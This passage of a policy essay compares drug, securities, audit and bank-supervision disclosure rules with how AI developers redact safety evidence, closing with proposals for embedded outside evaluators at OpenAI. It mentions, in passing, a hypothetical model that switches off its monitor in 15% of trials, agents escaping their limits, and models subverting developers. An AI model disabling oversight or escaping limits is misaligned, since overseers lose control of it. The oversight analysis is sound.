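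Both cases arose from individual requests under the EU's general law on access to documents, not from Policy 0070. That law also covers the EU's AI Office, so the rulings are a precedent for the Office to review a developer's Model Report passage by passage if someone requests the report. The rulings do not require the Office to do so, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules give it reasons for caution that the EMA did not have.

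### What the Tamiflu reviewers lacked

Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug made by Roche. The US health department said the drug would save lives and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) reports that most such claims, possibly all, came from one 2003 analysis that pooled ten of Roche's own trials. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

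Doshi and his co-authors belonged to a group at Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. Their 2006 review had relied on the pooled analysis. When they updated it in 2009 they asked Roche for the underlying data, and that December Roche publicly promised "full study reports" for the ten trials within days. It supplied about 3,200 pages, which did not include the full trial protocols or the history of changes to them. Its reasons for withholding the rest kept changing:

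| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2009 | Another group was starting a similar analysis | Roche could give both groups the data |
| 8 December 2009 | The reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement | It would have kept the data secret, and even the agreement's existence |
| 20 August 2010 | Some of the reviewers were unlikely to be independent | Roche gave no specifics when asked |
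| 26 April 2011 | The reviewers had all the detail they needed | They knew that what they had was deficient |
| 20 January 2012 | Regulators had access to the full data | The EMA lacked full reports on at least 15 trials |

In its answer of April 2011, Roche in effect decided for itself whether the evidence it held was material. The reviewers could not show which missing pages would change their minds, because they had not read them. They did have a good general argument that the missing pages could matter, since the parts they had already obtained revealed serious side effects in trials whose published papers reported none.

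The last row is more troubling for anyone who would rely on a regulator to review hidden evidence. The EMA apparently lacked those reports because it had never expressly asked for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had reviewed the same ten trials, concluded that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications and made Roche say so on the label. The American health department and the EMA both claimed that it did reduce them, even though the FDA's conclusion was public. Outside scientists could not use the evidence behind that conclusion to dispute the claim.

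### Full reports and a narrower argument

The reviewers obtained tens of thousands of pages from the EMA in 2011 through a freedom of information request, and Roche eventually released its reports too. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) had 107 clinical study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, for their review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They analysed 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants.

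In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time to first relief of symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions. About one adult in 28 felt nauseous because of the drug, and one in 22 vomited. Fewer adults on Tamiflu reported pneumonia, but nobody had verified those cases, and the difference was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the treatment trials "do not settle the question" of complications. They had previously accepted a benefit and now said that the trials could not establish one, which is a weaker claim than saying that the drug failed.

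Hurt and Kelly (2016), in *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, defended oseltamivir (Tamiflu). They pointed out that a later analysis, funded by an unrestricted grant from Roche, had, like the Cochrane review, found that the drug shortened illness by about a day. The Cochrane group counted everyone who had enrolled with flu-like symptoms, while the Roche-funded researchers also looked separately at patients with confirmed influenza and found that only these patients benefited. Among them, 9 of 1,591 treated patients went to hospital, compared with 22 of 1,302 on a placebo, though Hurt and Kelly considered this secondary result less convincing than the main one.

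Counting only confirmed cases is meant to exclude patients without the virus, whom an antiviral isn't expected to help. But the trials confirmed infection partly by a rise in antibodies, and Jefferson and colleagues found that fewer patients on Tamiflu had such a rise. If the drug affects who tests positive, the confirmed cases in the two arms of a trial may no longer be comparable. Readers could not have judged this problem from a journal article that reported only the headline result.

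Hurt and Kelly mainly objected that results from outpatients with mild illness reveal little about how the drug works in people who are dangerously ill. A pooled analysis of observational studies with more than 29,000 patients, funded by Roche, found that adults who took the drug within 48 hours of falling ill in the 2009 pandemic had about half the odds of dying. Such studies are open to bias because doctors choose whom to treat, but there are no placebo-controlled trials in severe cases to replace them. Releasing every page of Roche's files could not have shown whether the drug helps severely ill patients, because the trials did not study them.

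Later evidence on outpatients has supported the sceptics. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 analysis, found no clear reduction in hospital admissions. The best estimate from placebo-controlled trials was a 32% lower risk, with a plausible range from 61% lower to 17% higher. The estimated benefit shrank as trials without industry funding accumulated.

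Disclosure improved the dispute but did not end it. By 2016 both sides agreed on the size of the main effect and could argue about antibodies and study design, whereas in 2009 they had argued about whether anyone could see the trials at all. This gives some support to Cotra's case for publishing AI evidence, which is that other researchers can't improve on a private verdict.

### What companies left out of their announcements

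When the FDA declines to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains why. Until 2025, the agency normally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, and companies chose what to tell the public. FDA staff could read the letters, so they could measure what companies left out of their public statements.

In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared the agency's letters with matching press releases. They studied all 61 applications to the FDA's drug centre that first received such a letter between 11 August 2008 and 27 June 2013. Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, count 48 applications for conventional drugs and 13 for biological products among them. Lurie's team divided each letter and any matching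 press release into separate statements, sorted these into seven subject areas such as safety and efficacy, and checked which of the FDA's reasons appeared in both.

Companies' press releases included 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA gave in its complete response letters, or 14%. For 18% of the letters, the company issued no press release, and for another 21% it issued one that matched nothing in the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

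The 14% figure is a crude measure of harm because it counts a labelling problem the same as a death. A press release is also much shorter than a regulator's letter, so even a fair summary would leave out many minor points. But seven of the letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug than among those who did not, and only one company mentioned this. The other six left out information that was material by any reasonable standard. Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) noted that readers still could not find out which six drugs these were, because the letters remained confidential.

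A later FDA study found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the agency refuses to begin a review because an application is deficient. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 such refusals. Companies disclosed 16 of the refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons the agency gave for them.

### The FDA publishes its letters, with interruptions

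In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who had favoured the idea, later said that the obstacle had been the staff needed to redact them, and "never industry objections". *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the campaigner Josh Morrison in Life Science Leader, quotes this explanation and argues that the FDA still hasn't solved the problem.

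In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. That September it announced the release of 89 more, on pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. The FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains that the agency's own disclosure team chose the redactions. Capricor Therapeutics complained that the agency had published the company's letter without warning and misinterpreted its data.

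On 20 April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, asking for notice and a chance to respond before the agency publishes complete response letters (CRLs). FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* notes that the agency's rules already provide for this in some other disclosures. The petition also listed published letters in which the FDA had allegedly failed to remove confidential information, Fierce Biotech reported. The FDA stopped publishing the letters that month, confirmed the pause in July, and posted 14 letters within days of confirming it, according to Fierce Biotech.

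The legal basis is also uncertain. According to CSPI (2026), a consumer group that favours disclosure, the FDA had long treated even the existence of an unapproved application as confidential, and had said that it would need to change its regulations before releasing such letters. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argued that the releases broke the agency's own rules. The FDA has proposed a rule to remove the presumption of confidentiality. In October 2026 it recommitted itself to openness about its decisions in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), which cites the 2015 findings. Six weeks later Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported another apparent halt to the releases.

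The European procedure would address both Gottlieb's complaint and the petitioner's. If companies had to mark and justify their own proposed redactions, the FDA would need fewer staff for the work, and companies could object before publication without gaining a veto. The procedure would still need a firm deadline, or companies could use negotiations over redactions to delay bad news.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

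Drug regulators can spot a gap in a trial report because they know what a complete one contains. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a check of trial documents against 12 required items, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and what side effects occurred. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, and journal articles on 46%. AI has few settled tests and no agreed equivalent of the clinical study report, so an official who reads a developer's risk assessment may not know which results it should include.

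The EMA and the FDA also have more leverage than the EU's AI Office. A company cannot sell a new medicine until regulators approve it, so it has a strong reason to answer their questions. An AI developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval and keep selling it while the office asks questions.

A drug company also usually loses less by publishing than an AI developer does. Patents protect the medicine, and for some years the law stops makers of generic copies from relying on the original company's trial data to get their own approval. A secret training method has no comparable protection once rivals can read it. Policy 0070 also covers only the clinical part of an application, not the part on manufacturing, which holds many of a drug company's most valuable secrets. The 0.01% figure therefore describes documents that, in effect, already left out how the drug is made. It would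 be unfair to hold an AI developer to that figure across a report that mixes test results with training methods, but reasonable to expect something closer to it for the results alone.

Some AI evidence is also dangerous to publish because it could help people hurt others, which is rarely true of trial results. The EMA's test of economic harm does not cover this risk, so an AI regulator would need a separate security ground for redaction and staff able to judge it. The regulator could still apply the rule against blacking out whole paragraphs, because it is usually safe to publish the fact that a safeguard failed, even when publishing the prompt that broke it would be dangerous.

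In the invented case of the model that switches off its monitor, a regulator that followed the EMA's approach would probably refuse to let the developer cut the 15% result, but would let it hide how it had trained the model for the extra week. But the regulator could rule only on results it had received. Researchers record many drug trials in public registers before the trials begin, which helps regulators and outside reviewers notice when a study is missing. No comparable register of AI safety tests exists, so a developer that left the second test out of its submission would never have to justify the omission.

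## Company filings, audits and bank supervision

A drug company in Europe must persuade a regulator before it can black out a passage for commercial reasons. A company that sells shares to the American public usually decides for itself what to redact, but it may not remove material information from the contracts it has to file, even if that information is genuinely secret. The state AI laws have no such limit. What the company can redact therefore depends largely on what "material" means, a question American courts have worked on for half a century.

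### The reasonable investor

In 1969, National Industries owned 34% of TSC and proposed to take over the rest, paying TSC's shareholders in its own securities. The two companies sent the shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. It cited an investment bank's opinion that the terms were fair and mentioned a "substantial premium" over the market price. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. National's warrants traded at $5.25, but the bank had valued them at about $3.50 because the deal would add some 2.6 million warrants to the existing 487,000. A shareholder who used the prices printed in the statement would have calculated a 22% premium on ordinary TSC shares, compared with 2% at the bank's value for the warrants.

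A shareholder named Northway sued over this and other omissions. An appeals court sided with Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court set a higher threshold in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, or would have thought that it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The standard does not require proof that the fact would have changed any votes.

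The Court worried that under the lower threshold, frightened managers would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". But because managers control what goes into the statement, it also wanted doubts about an omission resolved in the shareholders' favour. The importance of an omission also depends on what else the document discloses. The statement had not mentioned that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did disclose that National held a 34% stake and had nominated five of the ten directors, so the omission was not obviously important. The Court left the question of the warrants for trial. At the share prices on the day the companies set the terms, the premium was 14% even with the warrants valued at $3.50.

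METR judged the cuts to its May 2026 report by whether they mattered to its own conclusions. Under the legal test, a judge or jury who has seen the missing fact decides whether it would have mattered to a hypothetical outsider.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the materiality test to events that may never happen. Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the buyer made its offer sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on the price and structure of the deal. The Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on balancing an event's probability and its magnitude. For a small company, being bought is one of the largest events possible.

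The Court also separated whether a company must disclose information from whether that information matters to investors, and similar questions are often confused in disputes over AI evidence. A good reason for keeping merger talks secret may affect whether the company has a duty to disclose them, but not whether they matter to investors. Anthropic's reply to the British committee gave commercial sensitivity as the reason for every cut, which doesn't show how important the removed material was.

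Companies have also asked for numerical cut-offs. In 2011, according to the law firm Proskauer, the Supreme Court rejected the drug maker Matrixx's argument that reports of side effects are immaterial unless they show a statistically significant increase in risk. Some users of the company's cold remedy had reported losing their sense of smell, and a reasonable investor could care about that before there were enough cases for a significance test. Similarly, investors in an AI developer could care about three escapes in ten thousand test runs, even if that is too few for a significance test.

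Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality*, jurors judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement or omission, not in hindsight.

### Unlikely harms and other people's losses

Whether an event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so a very unlikely event can be material if its effect would be large enough. In the invented figures below, an AI company is worth $100 billion. Its shareholders can lose no more than that, because they are not personally liable for its debts.

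| Event | Chance | Loss to shareholders | Loss to others | Average loss to shareholders | Average loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for late reports | 60% | $200 million | None | $120 million | None |
| Accident that ruins the company | 2% | $100 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | $5 trillion | $100 million | $5 billion |

The fine will probably happen and the ruinous accident probably won't, but the accident's expected cost to shareholders is about 17 times that of the fine. A company that disclosed the fine but hid the risk of the accident would be withholding the information that matters more to shareholders.

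An investor's test goes wrong for the catastrophe because shareholders have nothing more to lose once the company is bankrupt. By average loss, they should care slightly less about the catastrophe than about the fine. Everyone else's average loss from the catastrophe is 50 times the shareholders', so they should care about it far more than about anything else in the table.

Courts do not actually multiply the two numbers, and many investors would want to know about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything. But the test concerns a decision to buy, sell or vote on one company's securities, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it hurts the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. This is true even though someone who owns shares in the whole economy would also suffer from the $5 trillion.

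The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company disclosure, is not trying to widen the materiality test. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman and the head of its corporate disclosure division both want a "minimum effective dose of regulation" grounded in financial materiality. In June 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposed withdrawing rules that the agency had adopted but never put into effect. As with AI, much of the harm from climate change falls on people who own no shares. Filings for investors can still reveal useful evidence, as Anthropic's did about its research speed, but companies write them to cover what matters to investors.

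A law could easily adapt the test to cover what a reasonable member of the public would want to know when deciding whether a model needs more safeguards. A finding that the hypothetical model switches off its monitor in 15% of trials, when the limit is 10%, would meet that test regardless of its effect on the share price.

### From permission to spot checks

American public companies must file their material contracts, such as large loans, licences and supply agreements. Before 2019, a company that wanted to black out part of a contract had to apply to the SEC. It sent an unredacted copy, identified each passage it wanted to hide, gave the legal ground for hiding it and explained why investors did not need it. SEC staff could object before the redactions took effect.

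The SEC's *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K* (2019) now lets companies redact contracts filed as exhibits without first applying for permission or sending the SEC the unredacted text. Companies must note the omission in the index of exhibits, state it on the exhibit's first page, and mark each omitted passage with brackets. SEC staff check a selection of filings afterwards. They can demand the full contract and an explanation of the redactions, and can ask the company to file again with passages restored.

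Two commenters warned that companies would redact much more than the old system allowed. The SEC replied that the markings and later checks would remain, and that it expected any harm to investors to be "minimal". It also said that applications had cost money, taken up staff time and delayed deals.

The original rule let a company redact a passage only if it was immaterial and publishing it would probably cause competitive harm. The SEC soon relaxed the second condition. Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* links the change to the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision, which also made business secrets easier to withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. A company now has to state that the passage is immaterial and that it treats such information as private (Skadden, 2024).

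Both changes left the ban on hiding material facts in place. According to the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019), which the staff updated in 2024, a company may not omit material information from an exhibit even if it has always kept that information confidential. METR found that the missing estimate of the effective compute behind Claude Opus 4 was material and that Anthropic was right to withhold it. That finding would be impossible under the SEC's rule, which requires a company to publish material information.

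That is too strict to copy for AI, where the material fact may be a way of making a pathogen. The SEC's checks on redactions would transfer more easily. Its staff can ask for any redacted text, while California's disaster agency has no express power to ask for the text redacted from an AI report. But Skadden (2019) notes that the SEC staff's comments on redacted exhibits never become public, unlike their comments on the rest of a company's filings. Investors therefore can't tell how often the staff challenge redactions.

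### What the brackets contained

The rule depends on the idea that a passage can be valuable to a competitor but unimportant to an investor. Hayoung Yoon, an accounting researcher, doubts that many passages are both. In one contract that Yoon and two colleagues examined, the prices and quantities for aloe vera gel were blacked out. An investor trying to predict the seller's profits would want those figures as much as a rival would.

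*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) used trading data to test whether the text companies redact from their contracts matters to investors. The study covered contracts filed between January 2007 and April 2019 and followed share prices for 253 trading days after each filing. Prices took longer to absorb information when the contract had redactions. Company insiders, who knew what the redacted text said, also bought and sold significantly more shares just after a redacted contract was filed. Both findings suggest that the redacted text was valuable to investors.

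Redactions became 23% more frequent after the 2019 change, according to *Redacted* (2023), a summary from Yoon's university, SMU. The two commenters who worried that companies would redact more were right. It is less clear whether companies redacted too much, because applying to redact had cost money before the change, and some companies may have published harmless secrets to avoid the expense. Thompson and colleagues found that insider trading around redacted filings became more pronounced after the change, which fits excessive redaction, but prices absorbed information at the same speed as before.

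*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su, reports a study that used short selling to test whether companies were hiding good or bad news. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they work hard to uncover bad news. After adjusting for other causes of short selling, the study found that companies with more of it filed more requests to redact in the next quarter. Those companies later performed worse, and their shares were more likely to crash. Companies that asked to redact when short sellers showed little interest did better afterwards, as one would expect if they were protecting something valuable.

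A redaction can therefore hide either a problem or a promising product. Bao and colleagues' most striking example is Tesla, whose requests over two quarters of 2017 produced almost 3,000 redactions while the company lost $955 million. The redactions may have hidden bad news, but Tesla was also signing an unusual number of new contracts for a new car, and outsiders don't know what the redacted passages said.

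Research-heavy companies, such as AI developers, may have more innocent reasons for redacting their filings than most companies do. In *Survival of the most secretive*, Griffin, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that such companies redacted more after a competitor went bankrupt, mostly information with commercial value. Over the next three years, these companies filed more patents and were less likely to get into financial trouble. Griffin and colleagues conclude that they were more likely to be hiding good news from rivals than bad news from investors. However, if an AI developer discovers how to make models much more capable, that is good news for its shareholders but possibly alarming for everyone else.

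All of these studies rely on redactions that the companies marked. Saavedra (2023), in *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, looked for unmarked omissions in 2,204 loan contracts from 1995 to 2012, when companies still needed the SEC's permission to withhold information. Almost 73% withheld information that could be material, and fewer than 1% showed that the borrower had asked for permission. Most of the omissions concerned fees. A contract would state that the borrower had agreed to pay the lender certain fees "separately agreed upon", but the letter listing them was not made public. A careful reader could infer that the letter existed, but no bracket or first-page notice marked the omission.

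Saavedra found seven fee letters and estimated from them that hidden fees cost the borrower an average of 1.11% of the loan each year. The average loan in the sample had a disclosed margin of 2.80% above a benchmark interest rate, so the fees would have added about 40% to that margin. The estimate is uncertain because the fees in the seven letters ranged from 0.36% to 2.00%, and six of the letters came from the SEC's public database, so they had not stayed secret. The sample also included only loans that limited the borrower's spending on buildings and equipment, which made up about a quarter of the loan database it was drawn from.

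The gap between 73% and 1% is far too wide for such problems to explain. Counting official redaction requests would have made these companies look almost completely open. Lenders seem to have caused much of the secrecy, because they did not want their other customers to see what they charged. Borrowers who paid high rates had their own reasons to agree.

### How to read a blank

Traders are wary of a marked redaction even when the company has called the missing information immaterial. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, predicted that redactions would make traders more afraid of dealing with someone better informed. According to Saavedra's summary, they found that the part of the gap between buying and selling prices that reflects this fear widened, and fewer shares changed hands.

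Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, considered sellers that can prove their quality at no cost. The seller with the highest quality will do so. Buyers then know that the silent sellers are not the best and value them less, which gives the next best a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller is silent. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added the assumption that publishing harms a company, for example by revealing a secret to rivals, so some better companies can stay silent as well.

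To see how this works for safety evidence, let its quality run from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring), with every value equally likely, and let publishing it cost the company *c* on the same scale. A company that publishes evidence of quality *q* ends up with *q* − *c*. If every company below some level *t* stays silent, the silent ones have an average quality of *t*/2, and that is what sensible readers will think a blank is worth. A company exactly at *t* does equally well either way, so

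*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs *c*, companies with evidence below 2*c* stay silent, and the evidence they withhold is worth *c* on average. At a cost of 0.1, the 20% of companies with the poorest evidence stay silent. At 0.3, 60% stay silent, including some with fairly good evidence. At 0.5 or more, no company publishes, so readers learn nothing from a blank.

A redaction should worry readers most when publishing the information would have done little harm. By that measure, Anthropic's silence about how close its research speed-up was to twofold deserved more suspicion than silence about a training method.

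A company also gains from convincing readers that publication costs more than it does. Suppose readers believe the cost is 0.3 when it is really 0.1. They value a blank at 0.3, so the company publishes only evidence worth more than 0.4. The withheld evidence is then worth 0.2 on average, which means readers overvalue it by 50%.

The model makes strong assumptions: published evidence is true, readers know that the company has the evidence, every company faces the same cost, and readers reason correctly. The second assumption often fails for AI. If a developer might never have run a test, its silence is weaker evidence of a bad result, and readers can't tell a developer that withheld a result from one that never ran the test. Readers also have to notice that something was left out before they can hold it against the company, which is the best argument for marking omissions with brackets.

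People are also less suspicious than the model requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, at no cost. The other player guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more when the guess was high. In theory, only a player with a 1 should stay silent. In the laboratory, players revealed high numbers but often concealed lower ones, and many guessers overestimated the concealed numbers. Repeated feedback on what those numbers were made guessers more sceptical.

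Moviegoers seem to make the same mistake. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) that films that distributors withheld from critics before release earned more in American cinemas than comparable films, perhaps because some moviegoers did not take the lack of reviews as a sign of poor quality.

Trusting readers also cause more silence. If they treat every blank as average, worth 0.5, a company publishes only when its evidence is better than 0.5 + *c*:

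| Cost of publishing | Silent companies if readers are wary | True worth of a blank | Silent companies if readers assume the average | True worth of a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 | 80% | 0.4 |

At a cost of 0.1, trust triples the share of companies that stay silent. Professional investors learn from their losses, but readers of an AI company's safety report have little chance to learn because they rarely find out what was redacted.

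### Audit criticisms with a deadline

Another way to handle a redaction is to let an official read the redacted text and publish it if the company does not fix the problem it describes. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

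Each inspection report has a public part and a part that starts out secret. The public part describes audits in which the inspectors found serious faults, without naming the clients. The secret part contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its staff. The board publishes these criticisms only if the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within twelve months.

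The arrangement gives the firm a reason to act before the deadline, because publication appears to be a real threat. Albert Nagy's *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014) found that smaller audit firms lost market share after the board published criticisms of them. The arrangement also makes a report with no added criticisms easier to interpret. Once the board has reached its decision, such a report means that the board read the criticisms and was satisfied with the firm's repairs.

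Criticisms can stay private for much longer than twelve months, because the deadline applies only to the firm's repairs. The board then has to assess them, and a firm that disagrees with its decision can ask the SEC to review it. The board sent Deloitte a report in May 2008 and published its criticisms of the firm's quality controls in October 2011, almost three and a half years later. Clients who hired Deloitte in the meantime did not know about the criticisms. If a firm repairs its controls in time, investors who relied on its earlier audits never learn how weak those controls were.

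Confidential information can also leak to the company being inspected. Former employees of the board who had joined KPMG helped it obtain lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff reviewed some of that work before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that learned which tests an evaluator planned to run could similarly train its model on them.

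### Silicon Valley Bank's secret findings

American bank examiners have no such deadline. They rate each bank and issue formal findings about problems it must fix. The ratings and findings stay secret whether or not the bank fixes the problems, and the bank may not publish even favorable ones. Because a sound bank cannot publish its good rating, depositors learn nothing from any bank's silence. In the model, this is the case where every company stays silent and a blank is worth 0.5.

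Regulators want bank ratings kept confidential because news of a bad rating could ruin a bank that might have recovered. A depositor who hears about the rating has good reason to withdraw money before everyone else does, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. In November 2021, Federal Reserve examiners had issued six findings about its ability to cope with heavy withdrawals, and in 2022 they issued more about its management. The bank had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In April 2023, a review led by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, concluded that the examiners had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not pressed it hard enough to fix the problems they did find.

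Secrecy did not prevent the run. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for another $100 billion by the morning of 10 March.

Under a twelve-month deadline like the one for audit firms, any of the six findings still unresolved in November 2022 would have become public then, four months before the bank failed. The prospect of publication might have forced the managers to act during 2022. If they had not acted, publication could have started the same run earlier. The deadline would not have covered the main cause of the failure, the bank's losses on bonds as interest rates rose, because a deadline starts only once examiners issue a finding. They had planned a formal finding about how the bank managed that risk, but it failed before they issued one.

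The bank's published accounts had shown since the autumn of 2022 that the bonds it meant to keep were worth less than it had paid for them, and the gap was about as large as its entire equity. Some investors noticed, but most depositors apparently did not. A published figure is of limited use to readers who don't understand it, and a plain warning from an examiner might have reached people who would never read a bank's accounts.

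The usual defence of keeping bank supervisors' criticisms secret is that publishing them could start a run and destroy a bank in two days. This defence is much weaker for AI, because news that a developer's monitoring is poor cannot destroy the developer that quickly. A regulator could therefore publish the criticism after a deadline, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The public saw the supervisory findings about Silicon Valley Bank because the Federal Reserve released them after the bank collapsed. Other banks may have received equally harsh findings and fixed every problem, but their findings are still secret. We therefore cannot conclude from Silicon Valley Bank that confidential supervision usually fails, and nobody outside the agencies can work out how often it succeeds.

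## Proposals for controlled access and for checking hidden evidence

Bank examiners read almost all of a bank's records but publish almost nothing about them. AI researchers have looked for ways to tell the public more without revealing secrets to rivals. Some proposals would let a chosen outsider work with the secret material and report on it. Others would use cryptography or special hardware to let anyone check a narrow fact about material they can't read.

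### From an online interface to a desk in the office

Structured access began as a way to release models rather than to audit companies. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them through a cloud service. Users would get the safe abilities without receiving a copy they could modify. The developer would limit what users could do and would have to stop them from getting around the limits.

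An outsider who tests a model this way chooses the questions and can usually publish the answers without asking permission, though the developer can close the account. But the outsider sees only how the released product behaves and cannot test versions that only the developer's staff use.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what researchers would need beyond this. They favoured special research interfaces that would let outsiders, for example, retrain a model slightly or see the probabilities behind its answers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their work for the point that ordinary interfaces are too shallow and inflexible for much research, and adds that deeper access has to be reconciled with developers' worries about theft and misuse. Under such a scheme, the developer would decide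 which researchers get access, though they would still choose their own questions. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends standard rules for granting access and suggests that a US public research programme could set them. Such rules would make it harder for a company to admit only friendly academics.

A research interface still gives access only to a model, but most of the disputes of 2026 were about a company's records and practices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. The developer would have to give the evaluators whatever they asked for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. The burden of justification would therefore fall on the developer, whereas in METR's assessment of four companies every question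 had to be obviously relevant to misalignment risk.

Under this proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if that failed.

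Evaluators who work in a developer's office will overhear things unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off the premises, and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also acknowledge that developers may fear the legal consequences of evaluators' findings, including a court order to hand them over. That fear seems reasonable after California's lawsuit against OpenAI, but it concerns the exposure of damaging evidence rather than the loss of secrets.

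### Who sets the questions at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is placing six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

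Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had argued for this kind of assessment, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A definite claim gives both sides something to test and makes it embarrassing for the company to back away from it later, but it also limits the inquiry. None of the four claims would obviously lead Apollo to ask how many times agents had escaped their limits by accident, which became one of California's complaints.

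Under METR's agreement, OpenAI selected its largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run so far, and METR is to set its own priorities within that run. METR can sample successive versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. This should avoid a problem METR had in August, when OpenAI picked the first transcripts by searching for particular steps in the attack, but sampling one run would not reveal problems in another.

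OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Explaining the effect on readers is valuable because an evaluator who has seen all the evidence may be certain of a conclusion that readers can no longer check.

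The terms are more restrictive about conversations with employees. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. A formal attestation is better evidence than a casual remark, and the rule may let engineers speak more freely. But a company is least likely to attest to a remark that contradicts its official account.

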